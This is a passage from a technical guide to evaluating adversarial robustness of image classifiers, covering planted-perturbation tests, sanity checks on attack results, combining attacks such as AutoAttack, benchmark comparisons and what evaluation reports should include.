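Every boundary point is now an adversarial perturbation, so an attack that finds none has missed at least one. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95.

The test's difficulty needs tuning, because any attack passes a test that is too easy, and even an attack that works well on the real defence may fail one that is too hard. Adding inner points makes the test harder, and adding boundary points makes it easier. Moving the decision boundary closer to the planted points also makes it harder, because fewer perturbations then cause an error. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. The evaluator then tries about as many random points as the attack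 made queries. If random search does nearly as well, the attack's high score is little evidence that it searches effectively.

Three attacks on one defence gave robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the decision boundary was moved closer to the planted points, the two weaker attacks began to fail, while the strongest still succeeded every time.

They applied the test to thirteen published defences, several of which Tramèr and colleagues had also broken. Eleven of the original evaluations failed. One attack scored 0.04. Its code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack, so the network behaved differently from the one under evaluation. Freezing the statistics and using 75 steps instead of 20 raised the score to 1.0 and lowered the defence's accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. Another evaluation had ignored the defence's detector, which rejects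 suspicious inputs. The defence's accuracy fell from the reported 99% to below 12% once the attack targeted both the classifier and the detector.

The original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" used AutoAttack and passed only 60% of these tests, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. This was enough to distrust the reported robustness before anyone had a better attack, but not enough to tell how far off it was.

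### What a high score leaves open

Two flawed evaluations passed Zimmermann and colleagues' test. For one, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded on more than 75% of the images and Zimmermann and colleagues could not lower this rate. In the other, the attack had targeted the label that the network predicted instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error because the new classifier always labels the clean image correctly. Dbouk and Shanbhag's definition of consistency has the same gap, since it places no requirement on inputs that the network already misclassifies.

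Having only two labels also limits the test. An attack that perfectly maximizes cross-entropy can miss errors when there are three or more labels, but not when there are two. It can therefore pass the test and still have the wrong objective for the real network.

Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 0.95, so an attack that fails the test can still expose a weak defence. Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy evaluation.

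In a randomized ensemble, the members need different planted perturbations. If the same perturbation fools every member, an attack that averages the losses will probably find it, and the test will miss the main weakness of expected-loss PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends trying new attacks on deliberately broken models, and the 45° example can serve as one. Its true value is ½, but expected-loss PGD gives 1.

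### Cheap checks on the results

A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. If an attack fools the network on an image with a budget of 4/255 but fails with 8/255, it has missed at the larger budget a perturbation that it found at the smaller one. The evaluator has to compare results image by image, because the average can hide such failures. If raising the budget lets an attack fool the network on another 15% of the images but makes it fail on 5% where it had succeeded, accuracy still falls by 10 points.

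One test is to run the attack with a budget so large that the limits on true robust accuracy are known. With pixels scaled to [0, 1] and an ℓ∞ budget of ½, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier gives all of these grey images the same label, so on ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so true robust accuracy is zero unless the classifier assigns one label to everything. If the measured accuracy is above these limits, the attack has missed perturbations.

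A steady decline in accuracy over a short range of perturbation sizes does not rule out missed perturbations. In *DRIFT* (2025), accuracy under PGD by an attacker who does not know about the defence falls from 76.13% at 2/255 to 58.62% at 20/255. This passes the first check but is far from passing the second. The paper rightly calls these figures an upper bound and reports adaptive attacks separately.

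An attacker who knows the weights can still attack a similar network and transfer the perturbations, or attack only one part of the defence, so the extra information cannot hurt. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat it as a warning sign when an attack without gradient access beats one with it. Against the defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere", perturbations made on a simplified copy worked better than a direct attack. For a randomized ensemble, the most useful comparison is with attacks on its individual members. Such an attack exposes the failure in the 45° example, and it would have shown that the 61.10% reported for the ResNet-20 ensemble exceeded the possible maximum of about 51%.

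An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single large step, because it can correct its direction along the way. If the single-step attack does better, the longer search has probably got stuck.

Random search should not beat gradients either, but this check is weak in high dimensions. In the two-dimensional 45° example, the regions where a member errs cover 3.7% of the disc, so a hundred random points have a 98% chance of finding an error, while expected-loss PGD finds none. With 3,072 input entries, the same regions cover less than 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰ of the ball, so random search is useless even with the minimum of 10,000 random perturbations per image that *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests.

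*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports all five checks for its defence, whose accuracy under 20-step PGD is 43.65% with a budget of 8/255:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| One step instead of 20 | 76.31% accuracy |
| Perturbations transferred from another network | 59.17% |
| Budgets of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255 | 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% |
| Budget of 255/255 | 0% |
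| 100 random points around each image that survived PGD | No errors found |

The paper concludes that its method does not obscure the gradients, but these checks cannot establish that. Popovic and colleagues give the counterexample of Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network. It shows none of the five warning signs but is vulnerable to an attacker who averages the gradients over many random draws. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) found four more defences that pass the checks even though earlier attacks had overstated their robustness. These defences' gradients do not vanish, but one term of the loss dominates the other, so the attack searches in a poor direction.

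*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accordingly describes its own checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". The checks are still worth running because a failure is informative. If another attack or a smaller budget yields an admissible perturbation that the main attack did not find, this proves that the main attack is missing perturbations.

### Keeping the worst result for each input

An evaluator who has run several attacks can keep the most damaging perturbation for each input. For a set A of attacks, the reported robust accuracy is then

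average over inputs x of ( min over a in A of L(x + δₐ, y, α) )

where δₐ is the perturbation that attack a returns. The minimum is never above the value for any single attack. It is also never below the true value, because each δₐ is admissible. Adding an attack can therefore lower the overestimate or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The order of the two operations matters. Averaging first and then choosing the attack with the lowest accuracy throws away every error that only the other attacks found.

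A combination of attacks is consistent if it contains a consistent attack, and sometimes one attack succeeds where another fails. With biases of 0.7 in the two-member linear example, ARC finds the best perturbation at angles below 74° and above 91°, and expected-loss PGD finds it at all angles up to 91°, so keeping the better of the two results is optimal at every angle.

Combining attacks helps less when they fail on the same inputs. Suppose a network is vulnerable on 100 images, and each of two attacks finds errors on 80. Together they find errors on about 96 if their failures are independent, but only 80 if they fail on the same 20 images. In the second case their results agree perfectly, even though both attacks miss 20 vulnerable images. Agreement between attacks that share an objective and a search method is therefore weak evidence that they aren't missing perturbations. *On Evaluating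 Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which differ only in PGD's random start.

AutoAttack, the standard combination, runs four attacks in sequence:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with automatic step sizes.
- Auto-PGD on the difference of logits ratio, which is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so inflated scores do not make its gradient vanish.
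- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- The Square attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

These four methods differ from one another more than several versions of PGD would, but none of them adapts to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied.

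### How close current attacks come to the best known results

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They recorded the smallest perturbation with which it caused an error, which gives its reported robust accuracy at every budget. Taking the smallest perturbation found by any attack for each image gives the lowest known curve. Let A be the area under one attack's curve and A* the area under the lowest known curve, both up to the budget ε₀ at which the latter reaches zero. With a clean accuracy of c, the attack's optimality is

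(cε₀ − A) / (cε₀ − A*)

For example, if c = 0.9, ε₀ = 1, A = 0.36 and A* = 0.30, the optimality is 0.54/0.60, or 90%. The robust accuracy measured with the attack is then on average 6 percentage points above the lowest known values.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the best attack was a version of Auto-PGD that targets one wrong label at a time. It averaged 97.6% on the CIFAR-10 networks and 99.2% on the ImageNet networks. In the ℓ2 norm, the best average on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best attack in each norm missed smaller perturbations that others found.

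An attack's code mattered as much as its algorithm. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with its original code and 26% in the ART library. ART's version used five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in the ℓ∞ norm, the original code scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which used a different default loss, scored 97%. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it.

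Two further papers compare new attacks directly with AutoAttack. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, propose the Probability Margin Attack (PMA). It maximizes the highest probability of any wrong label minus the probability of the correct one. This difference is positive exactly when the network errs, so a perfect maximizer of it would be consistent. They tested PMA on 29 leading networks from RobustBench, alone and in combination with other attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, divide a fixed number of queries among several attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. They chose the division on 17 networks and tested it on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each. At the usual RobustBench budgets for ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and at 12 (CIFAR-10) and 40 (ImageNet)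 for ℓ1, the results were:

| Attack | Networks | Cost | Robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMA, ℓ∞ | 29 | 3% of AutoAttack's time | From 0.03 points lower to 0.37 higher |
| PMA and targeted Auto-PGD, ℓ∞ | 29 | 25% of AutoAttack's time | 0.02 to 0.15 points lower |
| PMA and 16 other attacks, ℓ∞ | 10 | – | 0.07 to 0.99 points lower |
| Smallest-perturbation attacks, ℓ∞ | 13 | 12,000 queries per image | 0.2 points higher on average |
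| Smallest-perturbation attacks, ℓ1 | 13 | 12,000 queries per image | 0.6 points lower on average |
| Smallest-perturbation attacks, ℓ2 | 13 | 12,000 queries per image | 1.5 points lower on average |

The ℓ2 budget for ImageNet was 3.0. In the ℓ∞ norm, the differences are tiny. On nine of the ten networks that Xie and colleagues attacked with all 17 methods, accuracy under the whole collection was at most 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack, or less than two images in a thousand, and most of the later additions found almost nothing new. The remaining errors may be few, but all 17 attacks follow gradients, so they could all fail in the same cases.

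AutoAttack misses more perturbations in the ℓ2 norm. On one ImageNet network, it lowered accuracy to 20.3%, while the method of Scionis and colleagues lowered it to 15.5%, so AutoAttack had overstated robust accuracy by at least 4.8 points. Extra computation explains only part of this gap, since their method had already lowered accuracy to 16.8% with 4,000 queries, compared with about 2,200 for AutoAttack.

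Since more queries can only lower a defence's measured curve, Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence early if an attack with few queries already puts its curve below that of an established one. This doesn't prove that the new defence is less robust, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound. In their example, the two accuracies at 8/255 are about 36% and 67%, so a reversal is unlikely. If the difference were one or two points, only a certified lower bound for the established defence could show that the new one is less robust.

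Nearly all the networks in these comparisons rely on adversarial training, so the small gaps are weak evidence about unusual defences. AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence by 51 points. Scionis and colleagues warn that their collection contains only gradient-based attacks and can't reliably evaluate defences that obscure gradients.

### Attacks that exceed the budget

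An attack can also make a defence look too weak by using inadmissible perturbations. This happened in the first version of the evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere". The attack ran in several stages, and the code limited each stage to 8/255 from the previous stage's output instead of from the clean image, so a pixel could move by 24/255 after three stages. Some perturbations were ten times the permitted size, and the paper overstated how far its attack had broken the defence. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack still broke most of the claimed robustness.

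The researchers now run the attack in one script, which saves the final images to disk, and measure the results in another. The second script shares no code with the attack and tests the saved images against the original data and defence. It should subtract each clean image from its perturbed version and check the norm and pixel range, so that a mistake in the attack's bookkeeping can't affect the result. An oversized perturbation is much easier to detect than a missed one, because anyone with both images can measure the difference.

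This error can take a subtler form when a defence uses random preprocessing. Suppose a defence errs on 10% of its random draws whatever the attacker does. An evaluator tries 20 perturbations with one draw each and counts the image as broken if any causes an error. The image will be counted as broken 88% of the time, although the true accuracy at that image is 90%. The evaluator should choose a perturbation first and then measure accuracy on fresh draws. Randomized ensembles with a few members avoid the problem, because the evaluator can compute L exactly.

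### What to report about the attack

An evaluation report should give readers enough detail to judge what the attack could have missed. It should state the threat model (the norm, the perturbation budget and the attacker's knowledge) and the search settings (the loss, number of steps, step size, restarts and random draws per gradient). It should also give the library's name and version, because implementations of Auto-PGD differ substantially. For a randomized ensemble, it should include the members' probabilities and whether the attack averages losses or scores. It should also explain how the evaluator chose among restarts, since choosing by expected loss can discard successful runs.

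The results should include:

- Clean accuracy and the number of test images.
- Accuracy at a range of budgets, up to one where it reaches zero. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking as the budget changed.
- The accuracy under each attack and under the worst result for each image, so that readers can see whether the attacks found different errors.
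- For an ensemble, each member's accuracy under an attack on that member alone.
- The score on planted perturbations, with the score of random search beside it.

Releasing the code, the trained weights and the perturbed images lets others check that the perturbations are admissible and try stronger attacks. The weights should be those of the network the designers evaluated. Without those weights, critics of "Ensemble everything everywhere" could not directly test its claimed 72% robust accuracy.
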